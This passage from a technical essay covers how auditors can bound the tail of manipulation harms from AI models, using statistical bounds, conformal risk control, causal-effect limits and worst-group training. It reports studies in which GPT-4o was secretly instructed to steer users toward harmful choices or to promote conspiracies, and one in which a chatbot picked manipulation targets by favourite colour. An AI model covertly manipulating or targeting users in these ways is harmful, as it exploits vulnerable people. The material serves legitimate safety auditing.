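DKW is loose in the tail because its band has the same width everywhere, even though sampling errors are smaller for rare events. If 20 people out of 1,000 shift by 40 points, the DKW upper limit on the true share is 5.9%, but a direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 2.9%. Several bounds use the smaller sampling error to give tighter limits in the tail.

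An older bound by Brown, which Pariente and Indelman restate, has a margin of 100 × √(5 ln(3/δ) / αn) points. Because α is inside the square root, halving it only doubles the sample needed for a given margin. At α = 5%, the large constant cancels most of the gain, but at α = 0.1%, a margin of 5 points takes about 8 million people instead of 600 million. Thomas and Learned-Miller found their own upper bound tighter than Brown's in most but not all of their tests. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the full range of the scale under the square root with the tail average itself, which helps when the tail average is low. The tail average is unknown, so the auditor has to solve the inequality for it.

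These bounds have the following values at α = 5% and 95% confidence when applied to samples that match the example population as closely as possible.

| Method | 1,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| DKW | 86 | 24 |
| Brown | 81 | 23 |
| *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* | 64 | 19 |
| Counting people above 1 and above 40 points | 29 | 17.5 |
| True tail average | 16.7 | 16.7 |

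The fourth row shows what an auditor would get by counting the participants above each of two thresholds and putting a binomial limit on each count. It does so well because the thresholds are in exactly the right places, and she would have to guess those places before seeing any data.

Newer methods are designed to get most of this gain without guessing. *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes* (2025) uses betting strategies to build confidence bands for a whole distribution. The bands adapt to how much the measurements vary and remain valid however often the auditor looks at the data, so she could stop recruiting as soon as the answer was clear.

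### Quantile and conformal risk control

Machine-learning researchers have turned such bounds into procedures for testing and adjusting models. *Quantile Risk Control* starts with a list of measured losses and a confidence level. It sorts the losses and, for each one, calculates the smallest share of the population that could plausibly have a loss that low or lower. These shares define a worst plausible distribution of losses, and the guarantee is the tail average of that distribution.

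The shares come from the Berk–Jones statistic, which uses the fact that sampling errors are smaller near the ends of a ranking. A truncated version ignores the lower ranks and applies its whole allowed chance of error to the tail. In one experiment, a vision model listed the objects in photographs and received a loss between 0 and 1 for each. With 500 photographs, the truncated version gave an upper bound of 0.42 on the average loss in the worst 10%. The ordinary Berk–Jones bound was 0.45 and a DKW-type band gave 0.97, while the loss on fresh photographs was about 0.21. Even the tightest bound was conservative, since none of the tail guarantees failed in 1,000 repetitions and the method permits failure 5% of the time.

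A developer can also use the procedure to choose among several versions of a model, but each version must then pass a stricter test. Testing 500 versions and releasing the best gives 500 chances of being fooled by a lucky sample, so the allowed probability of error for each version must be 500 times smaller. For a clean sample, this raises the 3 in the rule of three to 9.2. A developer who tries many versions and reports only the winner's certificate, without this correction, overstates the evidence.

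Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, adjust a language model's output rather than only testing it. They need prompts, many candidate replies to each, human ratings of how harmful those replies are, and an automatic score that roughly tracks the ratings. For each cut-off on the automatic score, they discard the replies above it and record the worst human rating among each prompt's remaining replies. They average these ratings over the worst prompts, add a margin for sampling error, and choose the loosest cut-off that keeps the total below the target. The deployed model then generates replies until one scores under the cut-off.

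The guarantee holds even when the automatic score is bad, and the only effect is that the model discards more replies. In an experiment with 10,000 prompts and 40 replies to each from Meta's Llama 2 7B, the method met toxicity targets for tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. However, a toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it supplied the automatic score.

The preferred version of the method estimates its margin from the spread of the sample, so its guarantee is exact only as the number of prompts grows without limit. For 1,000 people from the example population, it would do well at α = 5%, giving 22 points. But at α = 0.1%, the tail would be a single participant, who shifts by 40 points in about nine samples out of ten. With 19 others at the same value, the estimated margin is zero, and the auditor would certify 40 points when the true figure is 45. The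 theorem assumes that effects vary continuously, which they don't in the example, but spreading out the effects within each group slightly would hardly help. Chen and colleagues also tested versions based on DKW and Berk–Jones, which are more conservative but valid for any sample size. These are safer for a manipulation guarantee with a small α.

All of these guarantees no longer hold when the users or their prompts change. The same team addressed this in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), which adjusts the cut-off after every round. The method keeps a running guess at t in the tail-average formula and puts each new loss into that formula. If the result is above the target, the cut-off becomes stricter, and if it is below, the cut-off relaxes.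 After T rounds, the tail average of the losses that occurred is at most the target plus a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary picks every round.

In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, the toxicity of the worst 15% of rounds stayed close to the target while the researchers made the replies more and more toxic. A fixed cut-off, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, also kept toxicity down but rejected far more than necessary. The researchers also applied the method to a portfolio of American shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, where it overshot modestly in crises such as 2008.

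The proved margin is much looser than this performance suggests. At α = 5%, its leading term on a 100-point scale is about 35 points after 100,000 rounds and 11 after a million. The guarantee is also only that harm so far has averaged out near the target, which does little to help the users whose losses caused the method to become stricter.

### Replies are not people

The unit in these experiments was a photograph, a prompt or a round. A bound on the worst 5% of replies does not bound the effect on the most affected 5% of people. Someone who reads a slightly slanted reply every day for a year may end up with very different views, even if no single reply was bad enough to be in the tail. The tail of replies is also the same whether the harmful replies are spread across all users or go mostly to a few lonely people.

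The bounds work for any unit of observation, so an auditor can fix this by recording one number per person. The sample size is then the number of people, so 100,000 conversations with 1,000 users count as 1,000 independent observations. Deng and colleagues come closest to this approach. They extend quantile risk control to measures of how unequally losses fall on the members of a population, and they tighten the bounds for small samples. But they too worked with losses they could compute for each case, not with changes of mind.

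### The people a study turns away

All these calculations assume that every user is equally likely to take part. Studies of manipulation deliberately break this assumption. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed purchases or emotional problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful option, and one had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. The researchers recruited only adults with no current physical or mental illness, because the experiment might have distressed others. They also used hypothetical scenarios and explained the experiment to participants afterwards. The analysis included 233 of the 326 people who registered.

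The effects were large even among these healthy volunteers. In the emotional scenarios, 42% of decisions moved towards a harmful option with either manipulative version, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, about 60% did so with the manipulative versions, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both numbers). The psychological tactics added almost nothing to these rates.

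The study is a convincing test of whether manipulation is possible, but it was not designed to support a tail bound and could not do so. Each version had only about 39 participants per type of scenario, so even if a group had no severe cases, the rate of severe effects among users could still be as high as about 7%. The result would also apply only to people healthy enough to pass the screening.

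The excluded people may well be easier to influence. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the financial scenarios. Unemployed participants seemed to as well, though that result could easily be chance. Nobody with an illness took part, so this is weak evidence about them, but it gives no reason to assume they react like everyone else.

An auditor can calculate how much to add to the bound to account for users excluded from the sample. Pariente and Indelman's formula also holds when ε is the largest gap between two distributions, and leaving out a fraction s of users creates a gap of at most s. At α = 5%, excluding the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning raises the bound by as much as 3 points, and excluding 1% of users raises it by as much as 20. Excluding everybody with a physical or mental illness removes far more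 than 5% of the population, so the bound becomes vacuous. A certificate based on such a sample doesn't apply to the service's users as a whole unless the auditor assumes that the excluded people are no more susceptible than the rest.

### Ways of reaching them

*Simulated users* are the easiest substitute for real people, because a language model can play a person in crisis without putting anyone at risk. Sabour and colleagues object that such simulations lack the changing beliefs and emotions that make real people susceptible. Validating the simulations also takes a large human sample. To show that simulated effects match human ones to within 1 percentage point at every threshold, an auditor using DKW needs about 15,000 real people, even if the match is perfect. She could get the same result by applying the bound directly to those 15,000 people. Simulations are much better at finding failures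 than at ruling them out. If the assistant talks even one simulated user into something terrible, that justifies a closer look, but a million unharmed simulated users would prove little about real people.

*Usage data* from a company's logs covers almost everyone, including the people whom studies exclude. *Missing data as data* notes that finding no cases in nearly the whole population is much stronger evidence than finding none in a small sample, provided that people report truthfully. That condition is hard to meet for manipulation, because people who have been manipulated often don't know it. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that their guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The same caution applies to complaints about a chatbot. Logs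 can show how many users seem to be in distress and what the assistant told them, but not what those users would otherwise have believed.

*Oversampling* means recruiting more people from a vulnerable group than its share of the population, then weighting the results to match the population. It is the only one of these remedies that measures effects on the vulnerable people themselves. Suppose 0.15% of the 100 million users, or 150,000 people, belong to the group. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 of them. If the auditor recruits 3,000 members of the group and finds no severe case, the rule of three gives an upper bound on severe cases of 0.1% of the group, or 150 people. To find 3,000 members by random sampling, she would have to test about two million users.

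The ethical objection is serious, but it is strongest against experiments like Sabour's, in which the assistant is instructed to manipulate. Testing an ordinary assistant that these people already use, with a clinician on call and a rule for stopping early, exposes them to little that they don't already face unsupervised. An ethics board could reasonably approve that. A blanket exclusion protects participants but leaves much larger numbers of similar people using a product that hasn't been tested on people like them. Oversampling cannot reach a group that nobody has thought of. The auditor has to name the groups to oversample, so that part of the evidence lacks the tail bound's main advantage over a list of groups.

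## Why individual effects cannot be observed, and what that does to a tail bound

Every bound for a sample starts from a list of effects, one per participant. No experiment can produce that list, because each participant experiences either the assistant or the baseline, never both. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is separate from sampling error, so it would remain even in a trial that included every user.

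### What a randomized trial reveals

A randomized trial can estimate the mean effect without observing individual effects. If a coin flip decides who talks to the assistant, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their average beliefs is the estimate. This works because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages, which is not generally true of tail averages.

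Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online products. Half of users click under the old design, and half click under the new one. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked and led everyone else to click. Both explanations fit the data, as does anything in between.

Comparing the strongest believers in each group doesn't reveal individual effects either, because the strongest believers in one group may be different kinds of people from those in the other. The assistant could have moderated the views of people who would otherwise have been the most extreme while pushing an equal number of moderates to the extreme, and the two groups would have the same distribution of views.

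Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, shows how much this matters with two normal distributions. On a belief scale, the example could work as follows. Beliefs average 50 points in the baseline group and 52 in the assistant group, with a standard deviation of 20 in both, so the mean effect is 2. The trial can't reveal the correlation ρ between a person's belief with the assistant and the same person's belief without it. The effects have a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 − 2ρ), and the top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so

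tail average at 5% = 2 + 2.06 × 20 × √(2 − 2ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of effects | Tail average at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 43 |
| 0 | 28 | 60 |
| −1 | 40 | 85 |

The trial would produce the same data under all six rows. The last row is far-fetched, since it would mean the assistant turns sceptics into believers and believers into sceptics. A short conversation probably leaves most of a person's outlook in place, which suggests a correlation near 1. But the tail average is two and a half times as high at 0.9 as at 0.99, and the auditor can't determine from the trial which correlation is right.

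### What predicted effects can prove

A trial can estimate the mean effect on people with particular traits, such as lonely people over 60 who started out undecided, by comparing those who used the assistant with those who didn't. This mean is the *predicted effect* for everyone with those traits. Kallus proves that

tail average of predicted effects ≤ tail average of true effects

(The paper measures benefits, so harm is in the lower tail and its inequality is reversed.) The true tail average is the highest mean effect in any group of size α, while the left-hand side is the highest mean among only those groups that the recorded traits can pick out.

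Suppose a questionnaire flags 10% of the example population, including all 20,000 people who shift by 40 points or more. The flagged group's mean effect is 8.85 points, and everyone else's is 1. The tail average of predicted effects is therefore 8.85 at any α up to 10%, although the true figure is 16.7 at 5% and 40.25 at 2%. If the developer promised at most 5 points at α = 5%, the auditor can prove the promise false. A promise of at most 10 would also be false, but the auditor couldn't show it, so a predicted tail average below the promised limit doesn't establish that the promise was kept.

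The auditor can prove harm without good predictions. She can train any model on part of the data and use it to pick the 5% of the remaining participants who seem most affected. Within that group, she then compares people who used the assistant with people who didn't. If the model is bad, she picks the wrong people and gets a lower number, but it is still a valid lower bound on the average harm to the worst-affected 5%, apart from sampling error. Kallus's procedure also rotates the parts, so that every participant contributes to the estimate.

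Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people, using a hypothetical switch from privately run counselling to a public programme. The switch would have raised the share of people who found work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). But at 90% confidence, it would have lowered the average chance of finding work for a group making up 56% of participants, identified by traits such as age, education and salary target. A policymaker who saw only the overall average might still accept the switch, especially if the public programme were cheaper.

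Some members of the group would gain, so this doesn't mean that the change would harm 56% of people. The exact size is also a little less certain than it sounds, because Kallus tried a hundred group sizes and the 90% applies to each separately. Kallus found no significant risk when using only four traits (age, dropping out of school, African origin and living in the Paris region), so an auditor who finds no badly affected group may have recorded the wrong traits.

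### Upper bounds and what they assume

To certify safety, the auditor needs a limit on how far true effects can differ from predicted ones. If nobody's effect exceeds the prediction by more than b points, the true tail average is at most the predicted tail average plus b. This bound is little use in the example population, because the hundred people who shift by 90 points exceed their prediction by 81.15. The bound is therefore 8.85 + 81.15 = 90 points.

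Limiting the spread of effects is more realistic. If effects have mean m and standard deviation s, and the auditor ignores traits, Kallus's bound becomes

tail average ≤ m + s × √((1 − α)/α)

One proof starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which uses the mean of max(0, x), where x is a user's effect minus the threshold t. Since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the mean of |x| is at most the square root of the mean of x², we can bound the mean of max(0, x). Substituting this bound into the formula and choosing the best t gives the result. When the auditor knows people's traits, she applies the bound separately to each kind of person, with the same t for all.

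The effects in the example population have a standard deviation of 5.5 points. At α = 2% the bound is 40.4, close to the true tail average of 40.25, because the example nearly matches the worst case, a population split into two uniform groups, one of them of size α. At 5% the bound is 26, compared with a true tail average of 16.7. At 0.1% the bound is 176, which is vacuous.

The standard deviation of effects can't be observed either, because it depends on ρ. Kallus points out that it can't exceed the sum of the two groups' standard deviations, which it reaches when ρ is −1. This limit requires no assumption, but with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group it gives a 5% bound of 2 + 40 × 4.36 = 176 points.

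Good predictors of people's final beliefs tighten the bound a great deal. Suppose that among people with the same traits and the same starting belief, final beliefs vary by only 5 points in each group, and that the predicted effect is 2 for everyone. Then s is at most 10 and the bound is 46. If the auditor also assumes that ρ isn't negative, s is at most 7.1 and the bound is 33. That assumption seems safe for a short conversation, though the trial can't test it.

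### Counting the people harmed

Many harms are yes-or-no events, such as refusing a vaccine. Suppose 30% of people refuse it under the baseline and 32% after using the assistant. The fraction harmed is the share who would have accepted the vaccine but refuse because of the assistant. It is at least 2%, because refusals rose by that much, and at most 32%, because everyone harmed is among the 32% who refuse after using it.

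In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus proves the tightest possible limits on the share of users harmed when traits are known. For each kind of person, the lower limit is the rise in refusals, or zero if refusals fell. The upper limit is the smaller of two shares: those who accept under the baseline and those who refuse after using the assistant. The auditor then averages each limit over the population. If refusals rose from 30% to 38% in one half of users and fell from 30% to 26% in the other, the overall rise would still be 2 points, but at least 4% of users would have been harmed. The upper limit would remain 32%.

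A person who switches from accepting to refusing has moved 100 percentage points. For small α, the tail average is therefore the fraction harmed divided by α, capped at 100 percentage points. If 4% to 32% of people are harmed, the 5% tail average is between 80 and 100 points. So a threshold that seems reasonable for beliefs may be impossible to meet for actions, even when the mean effect is the same.

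In the French data, the lower bound on the fraction of people harmed by the switch to public counselling was zero when calculated without their traits, but above zero when traits were included, even after allowing for sampling error. The same was true of adding either kind of counselling to the standard service, so some people would apparently have found work with the standard service alone but not with counselling added.

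### Spread that could be effect or noise

Experiments on persuasion often record each person's belief before and after a conversation and treat the change as the effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Across six conditions, the model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign hidden aim or none, and either had access to the participant's profile or did not. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

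Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median change near zero. No group rated the statement twice without a conversation, so nobody knows how much of the spread came from the assistant. Some of it could also have come from people placing the slider carelessly or reconsidering when asked the same question again.

The 3.3 points combine conditions with opposite aims, so they don't measure harm, but they can illustrate the problem. If noise is unrelated to the effects, the variance-only bound at α = 5% depends on how much of the variance is real:

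| Share of the variance that is real effect | Standard deviation of effects | Bound on the 5% tail average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 99 |
| Half | 15.6 | 71 |
| A tenth | 7.0 | 34 |
| None | 0 | 3.3 |

In the top row, the bound is 3.3 + 22 × √19, or about 99 points out of 100, which excludes almost nothing. In the bottom row, everyone shifts by the mean.

The transcripts were a poor guide to how far each participant's rating shifted. Shen and colleagues scored each conversation with four published methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Only one score, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the shift, at just 0.137. Language models did better when asked to predict the participant's final rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at about 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best explained only about a fifth of the variance. Adding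 the participant's demographics and personality rarely helped. The abstract says that models underestimate shifts, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated them. These predictions also can't serve as traits in Kallus's bound, because they were based on the conversation and the bound needs traits that the assistant couldn't have affected.

Before-and-after changes are still useful, because noise tends to make the tail look worse. If the noise averages zero among people with any given true effect, the tail average of the recorded changes is at least as high as that of the true effects. An upper bound on the recorded tail average is therefore also an upper bound on the true one, though perhaps a very loose one.

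The condition is plausible for a single sitting but not for a year of use. Without the assistant, someone might have moved 30 points away from a false belief over that year. If the assistant kept them from moving at all, its effect on them is 30 points, but the recorded change is zero.

### Do persuasion effects differ much between people?

If persuasion moved everyone by about the same amount, the mean would be a good guide to the tail. The best evidence that it does comes from politics. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in contested and safe states, and early and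 late in the campaign.

Coppock (2021) claims in *Persuasion in Parallel* that different groups respond to information in the same direction and by about the same amount, but concedes that the effects are not exactly equal. In one experiment, an article advocating a flat tax moved Republicans by 1.13 on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54.

*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, 2023) is a discussion of the book by five political scientists. John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. James Druckman noted that the book doesn't explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message, or the effects of targeted messages. Both points matter for chatbots, which can adapt what they say to each user. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) had already re-examined earlier studies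 and found the effects highly uneven.

The evidence for uniform effects comes from the averages of large groups, so it is of little use for judging a tail. If the badly affected 2% of the example population were spread evenly across the parties, every party's average would move by the same 1.785 points, yet a hundred people would still shift by 90. Coppock grants that a recorded trait such as party may only be a marker for unobserved causes of people's different responses.

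Experiments with chatbots give some reason to doubt that effects are the same for everyone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,092 people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Only 7% of the first group moved 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 16% of the second. If each kind of conversation had moved everyone equally, we would expect the two shares to be similar. Part of the gap may arise because participants started at 55 on average and had more room on the scale to fall than to rise.

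These too are before-and-after changes, and the study had no group without a persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because earlier participants who discussed an unrelated topic had shown essentially no change in belief on average. But a tail bound requires knowing how much individual ratings fluctuate, and they can fluctuate a lot even when the average change is near zero. Since 7% of the first group moved at least 40 points, the tail average of the recorded changes at α = 5% is at least 40. If noise averages out as described above, the tail average of the true effects could be anywhere between the mean of 13.6 and the recorded tail average.

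So far, traits explain little of the difference in how easily people are persuaded. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for a right or wrong answer. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted better, by about 3.9 points per standard deviation on a questionnaire. Expertise didn't protect participants, and a scale designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion predicted it only weakly and inconsistently. If the questionnaire scores were normally distributed, the 5% tail average of effects predicted from that one trait would be about 8 points above the mean. An auditor who predicted effects from such traits could miss most of a heavy tail.

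### What repeated measurements could settle

The easiest improvement is to add a control group that rates the same statement twice without a persuasive conversation in between. If the changes in rating had a standard deviation of 20 points in the control group and 22 in the assistant group, subtracting the variances would leave a variance of 84 for the effects, which is a standard deviation of about 9. With a mean effect of 3.3, the 5% bound would fall from 99 to 43. The subtraction still assumes that noise is unrelated to susceptibility.

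A *crossover* trial, in which each person experiences both the assistant and the baseline, can reveal more. Suppose each participant discusses two randomly chosen topics with the assistant and reads baseline material on two others. This gives two comparisons per person, each combining the person's general susceptibility with noise. If the noise in the two comparisons is unrelated, the covariance between the comparisons estimates the variance of susceptibility. With a covariance of 25, the standard deviation would be 5 and the 5% bound would be 25 points.

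Studies of roughly this size already exist. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment in which 1,523 participants each covered about four topics. Its statistical model includes a separate baseline for each respondent, but a tail bound would also require a separate effect for each respondent.

A crossover trial has to test each person on different topics, because researchers can't return a person to an earlier state of mind. When Costello and colleagues corrected their model's false claims, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The trial therefore measures a person's average susceptibility over several topics, so someone who is resistant on nine topics and defenceless on a tenth will look fairly resistant.

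Earlier conversations can also change how people respond to later ones. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. By the last round, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. A crossover trial should therefore give participants the right answers only at the end. Withholding them until then also resembles ordinary use, where people often never learn whether the advice was right.

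Even if the auditor knew the variance exactly, the bound would be too loose to protect very small groups. At α = 0.1%, it adds 31.6 standard deviations to the mean, so a standard deviation of 5 points gives a vacuous bound of 161. For a tail that small, the auditor needs a reasonably accurate estimate of each person's effect. If single changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, estimating one person's average effect with a standard error of 5 takes about 40 topics with the assistant and 40 with the baseline.

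Few volunteers would complete that, but regular users have many more conversations in a year. A developer could randomly switch consenting users between a new model and an older baseline model, a few days at a time. Influence that carried over into the baseline days would shrink the measured difference, so this design would detect temporary effects much better than lasting ones.

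## Bounding the average effect in the worst-affected group

A developer can also list groups, such as teenagers, people over 70 and people in debt, and promise that the mean effect stays below a threshold c in each. The score for this *worst-group bound* is the highest group mean. If teenagers shift by 1 point on average, people over 70 by 3 and people in debt by 6, the score is 6, however few people are in debt.

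A randomized trial can estimate a group's mean effect without observing individual effects, which avoids the main obstacle to establishing a tail average. However, a worst-group bound covers only the listed groups, while a tail bound covers every group above a certain size.

The worst-group bound also holds when the mix of users changes. The average effect across any mix of the listed groups lies between the lowest and highest group averages, so the share of users in debt could rise from 1% to 60% and the bound would still hold. A tail bound at 5% holds only for up to a twentyfold rise, from 1% to 20%. Both bounds assume that the assistant affects each kind of person as it did before, and the worst-group bound also assumes that the people within each group stay much the same.

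### Training for the worst group

The standard way to train a model for its worst group is group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimization. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed a reliable algorithm for it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and tested it on classifiers that did well on average but badly on unusual cases. In one dataset, most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land, so a network could score well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of new pictures correctly, but only 60% in its worst group.

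The algorithm starts by giving every group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group, draw an example from it and measure the model's loss (its error on that example).
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

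Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2, 4 and 10. With η = 0.1, the third group has half of the total weight after one visit to each group, and two-thirds after two visits if the losses haven't changed. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst-performing group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Gradual reweighting fixed the instability and added less than 5% to the running time.

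Group DRO often made little difference at first, because large networks can memorize their training data, which leaves almost no loss in any group and so no worst group to prioritize. On a set of celebrity faces, in which blond men were the rarest group, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with or without group DRO. It rose to 86.7% when the researchers combined group DRO with a strong penalty that stopped the network from memorizing.

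Even with the penalty, small groups did worse on new data than in training. In the bird experiment, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

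When a developer trains an assistant this way, the measured effects are therefore likely to be most misleading for the smallest groups, which are often the ones the list is meant to protect, so the auditor needs participants who weren't used in training. Training is also harder than for a classifier, because each group's effect has to be estimated from a trial or from simulated users.

### When nobody knows who is in which group

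Many companies don't record the traits that matter. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of DRO that needs only a lower limit p on the share of users in the smallest group. Like the tail average, it reweights people to make the mean as high as possible. The tail average caps each person's weight w, while this method caps the mean of (w − 1)², called the chi-squared divergence. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a cap of (1/p − 1)² allows all the weight to be placed on any one group of share p or more. The highest reweighted mean is therefore an upper bound on every such group's mean.

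In the example population, with p = 5%, the cap is 361 and the bound is about 49 points. The tail average at 5% covers the same groups and is only 16.7 points. Part of this gap arises because the cap is larger than necessary. To single out a group of share p, the auditor gives its members a weight of 1/p and everyone else zero, so the mean of (w − 1)² is exactly 1/p − 1, or 19. Using 19 as the cap lowers the bound to 26 points, the same as Kallus's bound from the mean and standard deviation of effects.

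Either way, without group labels the calculation needs the spread of individual effects, which a trial can't measure. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that outliers can look like a badly served minority, as participants who move the slider carelessly would in a persuasion study.

Their experiment does show that training without labels can help a minority. They trained text-completion systems on tweets in African-American and Standard-American English and had 1,000 crowd workers try them. Among people typing the African-American tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results were slightly worse for people typing the Standard-American tweets.

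The researchers were more worried that badly served users would leave, so the next model would learn even less about them. Manipulation could have the opposite effect, since people whom a chatbot flatters or encourages may stay longer than others. The susceptible share of users would then grow, and a guarantee about the overall mean could fail even if no group's mean changed.

### How many people each group needs

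Suppose a study divides 1,000 people into 20 groups of 50, and changes in belief have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. Each group's mean then has a standard error of 22/√50, or 3.1 points. An auditor who wants to name the groups that the assistant harms has 20 chances of a false alarm, so she allows each test a 0.25% chance of one instead of 5%. A group's mean must then exceed the promised limit by 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points. If the limit is 5 points, she can show a breach only in a group whose measured mean is about 14 or more.

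This calculation treats recorded changes as effects. If she uses half of each group as a control, she compares 25 people with 25 others, and the margin doubles to about 17 points.

Certifying that all 20 groups are below a limit doesn't require the correction. The certificate is wrong only if the group with the highest true mean is above the limit and still passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The margin is then 1.64 standard errors, or 5 points without a control group. But the highest of 20 noisy means is usually well above that group's true mean. If the true mean were 2 points in every group, the highest measured mean would be about 8 on average, and adding the margin would give 13. With controls, the total would be 24. An assistant with such a small effect would therefore fail to earn a certificate for 5 points because the study was too small.

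To reduce the 9-point margin to 2 points, the auditor would need about 950 people per group, or 19,000 altogether. With controls she would need about 76,000.

Auditing one trait at a time can also miss harm to people with particular combinations of traits. Suppose an assistant shifts young men and older women by 20 points and doesn't affect young women or older men. If the four groups are the same size, the mean effect is 10 points for men, women, young people and older people alike, so the audit finds no difference. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, describe earlier work showing that a classifier can be fair on each trait separately and as unfair as possible to combinations of traits.

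Testing every combination of traits would take too many participants, because ten yes-or-no traits already produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A study of 1,000 people would average about one participant per combination, and more than a third of the combinations would have nobody even if all were equally common. A single participant can't be in both the assistant group and the control group, so the study couldn't estimate a mean effect for a combination with only one. Dividing the DeepMind studies' 10,101 participants this way would leave about three people per combination in each experimental condition.

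### Harm outside the list

If the list is 20 regions and the susceptible users in the example population are spread evenly across them, every region has the overall mean of 1.785 points, and the assistant passes a limit of 2. If the 20,000 people who shift by 40 points or more have all recently lost a close relative, their mean effect is 40.25 points, but the assistant still passes because the developer didn't list bereavement.

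A listed group fails only if it contains an unusually high share of susceptible people. If that share is f and everyone else shifts by 1 point, the group's mean shift is 1 + 39.25f. With a limit of 5 points, the group fails only when f exceeds about 10%, which is five times the rate in the whole population. Common demographic categories may not separate people that well, since Shen and colleagues found that participants' profiles rarely improved predictions of how far they would shift.

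A model can also pick its targets by traits that nobody would think to list. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, picked them by favourite colour. Group DRO over age, sex and income would not have discouraged this, as long as people who like red were equally common in every group.

### Testing more groups

One remedy is to test a large family of overlapping groups. Each of ten traits can be present, absent or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, from everybody down to people with one exact combination. Correcting for that many tests raises the margin only from 2.8 standard errors to 4.8. In a study of 1,000 people without controls, the margin would be about 5 points for a group of 500 and 9 for a group of 125. The obstacle is that the smallest groups have too few people, so it makes sense to test thousands of groups but leave out those below a minimum size. The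 tests would still miss an effect tied to an unrecorded trait, such as bereavement, unless that trait overlapped heavily with the recorded ones.

A related idea, *multicalibration*, requires predictions to be right on average within many overlapping groups. If a model predicted a 10-point shift from manipulation for some members of one of these groups, the mean effect on those members would have to be about 10. This would help a developer find badly affected people who make up only part of a group. But each combination of group and prediction needs enough people to check, so the samples get smaller again.

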